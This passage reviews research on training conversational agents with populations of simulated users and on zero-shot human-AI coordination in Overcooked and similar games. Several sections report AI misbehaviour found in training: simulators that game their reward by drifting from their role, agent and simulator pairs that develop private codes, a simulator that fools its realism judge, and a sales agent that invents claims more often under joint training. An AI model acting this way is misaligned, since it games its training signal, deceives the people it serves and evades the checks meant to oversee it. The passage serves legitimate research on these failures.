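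*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a negotiation game. Two players divide books, hats and balls. Each knows only what the items are worth to them, and both get nothing if they can't agree. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, against a frozen partner of the same size. It reached agreement in 86.5% of games with that partner, but in 52.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43.1% with GLM-5.2 and 17.9% with a copy of itself. The two larger models agreed with each other in 84.4% of games, so they were not especially difficult to deal with.

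### Drawing one reply from a list

The first remedy Yu and colleagues tested, Verbalized Sampling, changes only how the program asks the simulator for a reply. Normally the simulator writes one message. With Verbalized Sampling, it lists several messages that the customer might send, with a probability for each. If the agent has just asked which order a customer is writing about, the list might look like this:

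| Possible reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| It's order 4417. | 0.40 |
| the water bottle one | 0.25 |
| where do i find that | 0.20 |
| Can't you see that on your side? | 0.10 |
| ?? | 0.05 |

The program rescales the probabilities if they don't add up to 1, draws one message at random, and sends only that message to the agent. At the next turn the simulator writes a new list, which has to fit what the customer has said so far. In the calculation above, a simulator with this list would steer training towards strategy B.

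The method needs no extra training, so it works with commercial models whose weights the developer can't change. The probabilities are only the model's estimates, so the developer should check them against what people write at the same point in real conversations. Since the program draws each message separately, the prompt needs a persona that holds for the whole conversation, and before each draw the program should remove any reply that changes the task. Writing five messages instead of one makes the simulator's output several times longer.

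### Simulators that learn

The second remedy, Co-Training, trains the policy against a population of simulators that are also learning. In each round, the policy talks to different simulators. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights based on its scores, and each simulator's weights based on its own reward. A strategy that relies on one simulator's usual reply stops working when that simulator changes, and it may never have worked with the others.

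Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on Persuasion for Good, where one party tries to persuade the other to donate to charity, on τ²-bench, and on CooperBench, which tests whether coding agents can work together. Compared with training against a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling raised success with held-out simulators by up to 9% and Co-Training by up to 14%. Both also preserved the policy's diversity. They also report a similar gain in a study with real users, one of the few results in this field that extend beyond simulation.

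Confirming such a gain with people takes many conversations. To detect a rise in success from 50% to 64% in 80% of attempts, a study needs about 190 conversations with each agent. Detecting a rise from 50% to 59% takes about 480 with each. If the 14% is relative, success would rise from 50% to only 57%, and detecting that takes about 800.

Wang and colleagues provide separate evidence from a harder setting, in which an agent telephones people about buying a car and asks to add them on WeChat. They trained the sales agent and a simulated customer together, then tested the agent on 500 new customer profiles, with three conversations each. The simulated customers in the test shared no weights or prompts with those in training. The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter versions. The last column is the average over all conversations, calculated from the reported figures for one, two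 and three successes.

| Training customer | At least one success in three (%) | Success per conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of real calls only) | 62.8 | 29.9 |
| Frozen Qwen-3.5-9B | 78.8 | 42.9 |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6 | 52.9 |
| Three frozen large models | 64.2 | 31.5 |
| Customer trained with the agent | 89.6 | 58.9 |

The jointly trained agent did best, scoring 6 points more per conversation than the agent trained against the best frozen customer. Training on a mixture of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.5-122B (fourth row) was hardly better than imitation alone, and far worse than training on DeepSeek alone. Three large models aren't necessarily a diverse population, and this result is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found with their four restaurant simulators.

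Joint training also led the smaller, 4-billion-parameter agent to invent claims more often. Its rate of invented claims was 28.6%, compared with 9.7% for the same model trained against a frozen customer of its own size. An agent benefits from inventing claims when the customer believes them. The 9-billion-parameter agent did not have this problem, with a rate of 8.5%. The evaluation did not include real customers.

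### An earlier attempt, tested on people

Earlier simulators that learned to be varied had looked promising. Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to play people looking for a restaurant in *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*. The network chose the user's next act, such as naming a price range, without writing sentences. A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish these choices from those of real users in recorded dialogues. The simulator's reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a real user had made the choice. After training the simulator, the researchers froze it and trained policies against it.

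The adversarial simulator was more varied than one trained only to imitate the recorded users, with an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of 2.21 compared with 1.55. It predicted real users' next acts less accurately, with an F-score of 34 out of 100 compared with 49. Even so, the policies trained against it succeeded more often across a range of test simulators, 82.9% compared with 74.6%. So the simulator that best predicts the average user is not always the best one to train with. Increasing the imitation training before the adversarial stage from one pass through the recorded dialogues to 10 or 30 removed the benefit, and the policies' success fell to about 65%.

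Nearly all of the 8-point advantage came from tests with a rule-based simulator, where the figures were 88.7% and 72.7%, compared with 77.2% and 76.4% with neural simulators. The researchers note that the rule-based simulator can get stuck in a loop, which may exaggerate differences between policies.

Yu and colleagues then recruited people online to hold 613 conversations with the trained systems. Participants said they got all the information they wanted in 88.2% of conversations with the policies from the adversarial simulator, 86.6% with those from the imitating one, and 88.5% with those from the rule-based one. With about 200 conversations per group, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The adversarial group had the best average on all four rating questions, but only narrowly. For naturalness, it scored 4.70 out of 6, compared with 4.44 for the imitating group. An 8-point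 gain in simulation shrank to less than 2 points with people, so the human study matters more than the results with held-out simulators.

### How learning simulators go wrong

A simulator that learns changes in whatever direction its reward favours, which may not be towards real people.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SEAD*, trained an agent that calls restaurant owners and persuades them to join a promotion. When they also trained the model playing the owner, it drifted from its role and learned to keep the agent's success rate near 50% by accepting or refusing regardless of what the agent said. An agent learns nothing from such owners, because its score no longer depends on its replies. Models can also drift without further training. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* reports that language models often contradict their earlier statements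 or abandon their persona, and that rewarding consistency reduced these inconsistencies by more than 55%. Tennenholtz and colleagues found, however, that some inconsistency is realistic.

If a simulated customer and the agent share a reward, such as a score of 1 when the final database is correct, they can develop a private code. For example, the customer might come to open with "Good day" when she wants a return and "Hello" when she wants an exchange, and the agent would then file the request without asking. Their score would rise, but real customers don't know the code. Training with many partners makes a code harder to establish, because all of them would have to learn it. Running many learning models takes a lot of compute, so *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* proposes letting the members of a population share some of their weights.

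In the negotiation game, joint training did not lead to a private code. The two 9-billion-parameter players that Wang and colleagues trained together reached agreement with each other in 97.4% of games, and the first player reached agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98.4% and with GLM-5.2 in 94.8%. But it reached agreement with a copy of itself in only 71.9% of games, so its success still depended somewhat on its partner.

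**Impossible users.** If the simulator is rewarded when the agent fails, its best strategy is to play a customer who never gives the order number or says no to everything. Making users more difficult isn't useful if the agent can't overcome the difficulty. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) removed information the agent needed from the user's messages before they reached the agent. Training on these conversations made the agent no better with such users than training on complete messages did, and asking again recovered little.

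### Keeping simulators human

The most direct safeguard is to reward the simulator for behaving like a person, whatever happens to the agent. Wang and colleagues rewarded the sales agent mainly for the outcome of the call, and the customer for realistic behaviour and sensible decisions, as judged by DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also kept the customer close to real ones in several ways:

- They first trained the models to imitate about 50,000 transcripts of real calls.
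- A penalty discouraged the customer from moving far from this starting point.
- The customer's learning rate was a tenth of the agent's, and it updated half as often.
- In 20% of rounds, the agent faced an older version of the customer, so that it would not forget how to handle earlier behaviour.

A realism reward depends on the quality of its judge, and Gul and colleagues found that a simulator can learn to fool a judge that isn't updated. According to *AutoSim* (2026), a method called DIAL applies Keizer and colleagues' idea to conversations about mental-health support. It trains the simulator until a discriminator can hardly tell it from real users, and restores variety that imitation training had removed.

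A second approach lets only the choice of customer adapt. After their trained restaurant owners went wrong, Dai and colleagues left the model playing the owner alone, which also halved the memory that training needed. A separate program picked each owner's starting levels of cooperation, emotion and trust from 120 combinations. If the agent succeeds with a combination at rate *p*, the program chooses that combination with a probability proportional to

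1 − |p − 0.5|.

This favours owners with whom the agent succeeds about half the time. The agent succeeded in 52.0% of calls after training, up from 38.7% before, but the test used the same kind of simulated owner as in training.

The formula only weakly limits training on customers who are impossible to serve. If the agent's success rates with three kinds of customer are 0, 0.5 and 0.9, their weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.6, so the impossible kind still gets 24% of training. Weights of p · (1 − p), where p is the success rate, would give that kind nothing and the middle kind 74%. They would also drop customers the agent can't serve yet but could learn to serve. The developer can keep these customers in training by giving them a small minimum share, provided that an agent with the correct steps in its instructions has succeeded with them.

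Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, let an AI coding agent edit the training set-up while training runs. The agent reads the logs and can change the rewards, the training settings and the simulated user's rules, such as when to reveal a detail. Some of the simulated users follow explicit rules and the rest are language models, and the agent can adjust the mix. A check screens each edit before it takes effect. The test users stay fixed, and the agent has no access to them.

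On ColBench, a benchmark in which the agent must draw out hidden details, a small model trained this way reached a success score of 0.600, compared with 0.439 for the strongest earlier method. The simulated users probably contributed little of that gain, because an even mix of rule-based and language-model users, without the other changes, scored 0.213, compared with 0.200 for language-model users alone. On τ²-bench's shop tasks, the method scored 18.1%, below the earlier method's 24.4%. There was no test with people.

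Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, define the aim more precisely. They set up a game in which one player searches for the policy whose results differ most between simulator and reality, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. If V(π) is policy π's average score, the simulator should minimise

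the largest value, over all policies π, of |V(π) in reality − V(π) in simulation|.

In the order-number example, the difference is 0 for strategy B and 0.375 for strategy A, so this game would focus on the replies that make A look good. The simulator is rewarded only for being accurate where a policy could exploit it, not for being difficult. In simulated control problems, the method reduced prediction errors in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. With customers, it would need real people's responses to each exploitative policy, which means deliberately giving people an agent that serves them badly.

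Another option is to freeze the simulator before the agent starts to learn, which avoids the instability of simulators that keep learning. Phan and colleagues do this with a simulator trained on human conversations.

If the shop's developer trains simulators with the agent, the fixed panel of test customers should include frozen copies of the original simulators. If success rises with the current simulators but falls with the originals, the agent and its current partners may have developed a private convention. If success falls only with the current simulators, they may have become impossible to serve, which the developer can check by testing them with the agent that has the correct steps. The developer should also repeat the comparison with human conversations at every checkpoint, because simulators can drift from human behavior even when the agent's success rates look normal.

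## Evidence from human partners in cooperative games

Few conversational policies trained against varied simulated users have been tested with real users, and most of those tests were too small to rank the methods reliably. Researchers who build game-playing agents have tested the same idea with people since 2019. Their agents train with simulated teammates and then play with an unfamiliar person, a problem known as zero-shot coordination. Most of these human tests use the same game, so their results can be compared.

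### A kitchen for two cooks

In the video game Overcooked, players run a kitchen together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simplified version in which two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. At every step, a player can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with what is in front of them. The five standard kitchens call for different kinds of cooperation. In Coordination Ring, the cooks collide unless both walk around a loop in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and dishes and must pass them over a counter to the other, who has the pots.

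The usual way to train an agent for a two-player game is self-play, in which it learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go, a competitive game in which a human opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that has prepared for a perfect opponent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent takes the route worth 8 points because it expects its partner to make the matching choice, and it gets 1 point when the partner doesn't.

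Agents trained with copies of themselves also settle on arbitrary habits. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person decided to fill the bottom one, the agent waited for soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the agents would move in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues trained their agent with an imitation of a person instead of a copy of itself. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the recordings in half, and trained a small network on each half to predict the players' next moves. One network became the agent's training partner, and the other took the place of people in simulated tests.

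Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, then each played with one agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around a rigid partner. Since each participant played with only one agent, the study compared scores and not preferences.

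The agent trained with the human model also beat agents from a small population that had trained together. That method regularly replaced the worst members with altered copies of the best, so populations trained this way tend to converge on one way of playing. Carroll and colleagues suggested a better population of several models of people. They wrote that the models needn't be accurate "as long as in aggregate they cover the range of possible human behavior", and called this a variant of domain randomization.

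### Partners who are still learning

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) produced a varied population of training partners without recording any people. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, each from a different random start, so that the agents would develop different habits. They kept three versions of each agent: the untrained network, which acts more or less at random, a version that had reached half of its final score, and the fully trained version. They then froze all 96 partners and trained a new agent to play well with them, a method they named Fictitious Co-Play.

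The unfinished versions mattered most. The table shows average deliveries per game with three kinds of unfamiliar simulated partner.

| Partner in the test | Different starts and skill levels | Different starts only | Different starts and network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

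Varying the partners' network architectures helped when every partner was fully trained, but gave no further benefit once the population included weaker partners. People in this game stand still much of the time, and the agents' movements suggest that training with weaker partners helps because it exposes an agent to teammates who do this, which self-play rarely does.

Strouse and colleagues tested the agents with 114 people recruited through Prolific. Each person played 20 one-minute games with different agents, earned $0.10 per dish, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model. Removing partially trained partners from training also lowered performance with people.

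People also preferred the new agent to every alternative, but the evidence for this is weaker. Against the agent trained with a human model, the p-value was 0.047, which would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons the researchers made. That agent was also a weak baseline, because its human model was trained on half of five recorded games per kitchen, about a third of the data that Carroll and colleagues used.

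People made about as many deliveries with the human-model agent as with an agent from a population trained together, but when asked, they clearly preferred the human-model agent. Later studies also asked people to compare agents. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), for example, 130 students played five pairs of games, one game in each pair with the new agent and the other with an older agent.

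### Where variety in style runs out

All 96 of those partners had trained for the same reward, so they differed in skill and in how they made soup, but not in which soup they wanted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows the consequence in a kitchen that also has tomatoes. The human player collects only tomatoes to make tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent still adds onions, which ruins the order. The paper proposes including partners with different preferences, even ones that lower the score.

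A developer can also reward partners directly for being different. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, describe their method as domain randomization over partners. While the population trains, each member receives at every step

R − α · log p̄(a),

where R is the game's reward, p̄(a) is the probability of the chosen action averaged over the whole population, and α sets how much variety counts. Suppose there are two partners in Coordination Ring. If both always walk clockwise, p̄ is 1 and the bonus is 0. If one walks clockwise and the other anticlockwise, p̄ is 0.5 for each and both earn 0.69α.

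Two partners who each toss a coin at every step would receive the same bonus of 0.69α. The bonus can therefore be the same for a population of consistent partners who differ from one another and a population of identical partners who act erratically, but an agent can learn to recognise a partner's habits only in the first. Simulated customers whose message length varies at random have the same fault, because that variation gives the agent no habit to recognise.

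Zhao and colleagues then trained the final agent more often with the partners it found hardest. With a simulated human partner, an agent trained with a population of five did better than one trained with a Fictitious Co-Play population of ten. In games with people from Mechanical Turk, their agent had the best average score over the five kitchens, about the same as pairs of people. The evidence against older methods is weaker than it looks because the researchers reused Carroll and colleagues' scores for self-play and for the population trained together, which came from participants recruited in an earlier round. The researchers compared scores but not which agent people liked better.

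### Sampling partners from a model

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that trains a model to generate unlimited new partners instead of relying on a fixed population of 5 or 96. An encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that summarise how one player behaved, and a decoder predicts that player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. To create a partner, the program draws 16 new numbers at random, and the decoder uses them to choose the partner's actions for a whole game. Partners whose numbers lie between those of two recorded styles behave like a blend of the two.

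The recordings can come from simulated partners, people or both. To steer the model towards human play, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it on a few dozen human games and centred the random draw on the average of the encoder's outputs for those games.

Eighty people from Prolific played one-minute games with nine agents in the two hardest kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second is a new version of the first, with both onion and tomato soup. The table shows average scores for agents trained with the partners themselves ("direct") and with partners sampled from a model of them ("sampled"). The CoMeDi method builds a population from partners that score badly with one another.

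| Source of the partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, sampled | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum entropy, steered towards people | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

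Sampling from a model raised the score significantly in six of the eight direct comparisons. With human games in the harder kitchen, it lowered the score, though not significantly. The steered version scored highest in both kitchens. The paper reports that this version beat the best earlier method by 60% and 43%, but the scores in the table give leads of 20% and 9%. The lead in the harder kitchen was not significant. In Counter Circuit, the lead is 15 points, less than one extra soup per game.

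These results contradict the earlier finding that human data is unnecessary. In the harder kitchen, an agent trained with one simple model of people beat the agents trained directly with each of the three simulated populations. In Counter Circuit, it scored twice as high as the Fictitious Co-Play agent. Liang and colleagues built the Fictitious Co-Play population from 8 agents instead of 32. In simulated tests by Strouse and colleagues, that change reduced deliveries by only about 14%, so other differences between the two studies must also have contributed to the different results.

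The CoMeDi row shows that a generative model can't produce play styles missing from the recordings it was trained on. Mixing onions and tomatoes in one pot can ruin a game, so CoMeDi avoided putting onion cooks and tomato cooks in the same population, and all of its partners made onion soup. Agents trained with these partners, directly or through the generative model, never learned to use tomatoes and did badly with people. Liang and colleagues called this "garbage in, garbage out". Rahman and colleagues' minimum coverage sets address the same weakness in theory.

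People's ratings mostly followed the scores. One exception was the human-model agent that trained with sampled partners, which people rated more favourably than the one trained directly, although it scored lower in the harder kitchen. Participants improved as they played, and about half described themselves as new to Overcooked. A person can make up for a bad teammate by doing the work alone, in which case the score doesn't reflect the teammate's faults.

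The simulated test alone would have misled the researchers. Paired with a stand-in for people, the steered agent did no better than the agent trained with the human model. Liang and colleagues expected this, because the human-model agent had trained with a network of the same kind as the stand-in and could exploit its patterns of play. A developer who tests a support agent only on simulated customers of the kind it trained with faces the same risk.

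### Varying the kitchen

Another approach keeps a single partner and varies the task. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play in a new kitchen every game. Their generator can build up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens and places the essential objects within reach, so every task is solvable.

A smaller game illustrates why varying the environment helps. Two players stand on a grid and earn points while they occupy different green squares. If two copies of an agent always train on the same grid, they can settle on one going up and the other down, which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. When the squares and starting positions change every time, a fixed rule like "go up" no longer works, and the agent has to learn to watch where the other player is heading. On a grid they had never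 trained on, agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, while an ideal player would score 0.955. An agent trained with a varied population on one fixed grid coped with new partners there but failed when the squares moved.

In Overcooked games with people, agents trained on many kitchens scored higher than agents trained with populations of partners, and participants rated them highest of all the methods. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training on arbitrary kitchens might make self-play workable. For a support agent, the equivalent is varying the catalogue, rulebook and database contents, which a program can do and which takes less work than inventing new customers. It can't replace varied customers, though. A copy of an Overcooked agent is a plausible teammate because both cooks have the same job, but a support agent's job differs from a customer's,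 so a copy of it would simulate customers poorly.

The success of varied kitchens raises the question of what agents learn from varied partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added to self-play training some situations that an agent might reach with an unknown partner. This removed most of the agents' difficulty in playing with strangers. The researchers conclude that agents failed in Overcooked mainly because they met unfamiliar situations, and seldom because cooperation itself was difficult, so the game is unsuitable as a test of coordination with strangers. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and thought it unlikely.

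If Gessler and colleagues are right, developers can get part of the benefit of a diverse population without building one. The shop's developer could start some practice conversations halfway through a recorded chat, with an angry customer and a half-completed return, and let an ordinary simulator continue from there. This would not teach the agent to work out over several turns what kind of person it is talking to. OvercookedV2 adds kitchens that require players to develop a way of signalling to each other during the game, and Gessler and colleagues argue that these need new training methods.

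In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained with varied, deliberately imperfect partners played one-minute games with 40 people, and the results again favoured this kind of training. But the study used the original Overcooked kitchens, so Gessler and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

### The size of the population

With Fictitious Co-Play, deliveries alongside a simulated human partner rose from 8.4 with 4 trained partners to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off, with 10.4 for 64 and 10.8 for 128. Larger populations need more computing resources because each partner is a separate network. In *Scalable Population Training for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this increase by using one large shared network with a small separate output section for each partner. The same method appeared in 2026 as *Efficient Reinforcement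 Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*.

The researchers tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. In the five-player game, the average score with 40 unfamiliar agents was 6.2 for a population of 2, 11.4 for populations of 5 and 8, and 9.1 for 15. Two other training methods also did worse with 15 partners than with 8. The researchers call for more work on why scores fell with 15. One possible reason is that they kept the length of training the same, so each partner in a larger population got less practice. The drop may also be partly noise, because it is about as large as the uncertainty in the scores.

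The same study has a result relevant to exaggerated personas. Its training objective rewards partners for choosing different actions in the same situation. Without that reward, the partners became nearly identical. When the reward's weight was ten times the best setting, the partners were no more varied but played worse, and so did the agent trained with them.

These tests of population size did not involve people, and the figures of 32 partners for a cooking game and 8 for a card game don't show how many simulated customers a shop's AI system would need. The method is more useful: increase the population step by step while keeping total training fixed, and stop when results with unfamiliar partners level off.

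### Partners who don't react

A simulated partner that reacts sensibly can make an agent careless. In driving, the other cars brake when the agent cuts in, and the agent learns to rely on it. *Recorded-PBT* (ICML 2026) therefore replays recorded drives from a varied population, so the other cars follow the same path whatever the agent does. In a driving simulator, this led to fewer collisions and more successful trips than ordinary population training when the traffic did not react, including in replayed human drives. The two methods performed about equally well with traffic that reacts. The study involved no live drivers.

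A recording of a car can still be used when the agent takes a different route, but a recorded customer's answer is useless once the agent asks a different question. Developers can still apply the principle without recordings. Many simulated customers correct the agent when it picks the wrong order, so an agent that trains only with them has little reason to check. Some simulated customers should accept the wrong order without comment, so that the mistake appears in the final database and the agent loses its reward.

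### From kitchens to conversations

The strongest lesson for conversation is to vary how competent the simulated users are. Removing weak partners from training more than halved the deliveries with a simulated human partner, and it also reduced performance with real people. Strouse and colleagues got weak partners without extra work by saving copies of their networks during training. An early copy of a language model produces broken text instead of acting like a confused customer, so the shop's developer has to deliberately simulate customers who misread an instruction, open the wrong order or stop answering.

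Liang and colleagues trained their best agent on a wide simulated population, which they had shifted towards real behaviour using a few dozen human games. The shift added 10 points in one kitchen and 5 in the other, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. For the shop, a modest set of recorded chats may be better used to adjust a broad simulated population than to train one simulator from scratch.

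The way these populations get their variety is harder to transfer to simulated customers. A cook has six possible actions, and the rules of the kitchen push even a randomly initialised network towards sensible cooking, so 32 networks with different random starts become 32 different, usable partners. A shop's reward wouldn't teach a random network English. Simulated customers therefore have to start from a language model trained on human text, and 32 customers built on one model share its habits from the beginning.

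The two cooks in Overcooked also share a goal, so a teammate may be slow or stubborn but is never trying to cheat. These experiments therefore provide no evidence about adversarial customers. Most participants were paid to stay until the end, so they could adapt to an awkward partner over 20 games, whereas a customer with an awkward support agent can leave.

The score in Overcooked is the number of soups. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method needs a known, fixed reward, and that it may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task. Customers' judgments of which conversations went well already differ from the results of the shop's automatic check, so a human test should also ask customers which agent they would rather talk to again.
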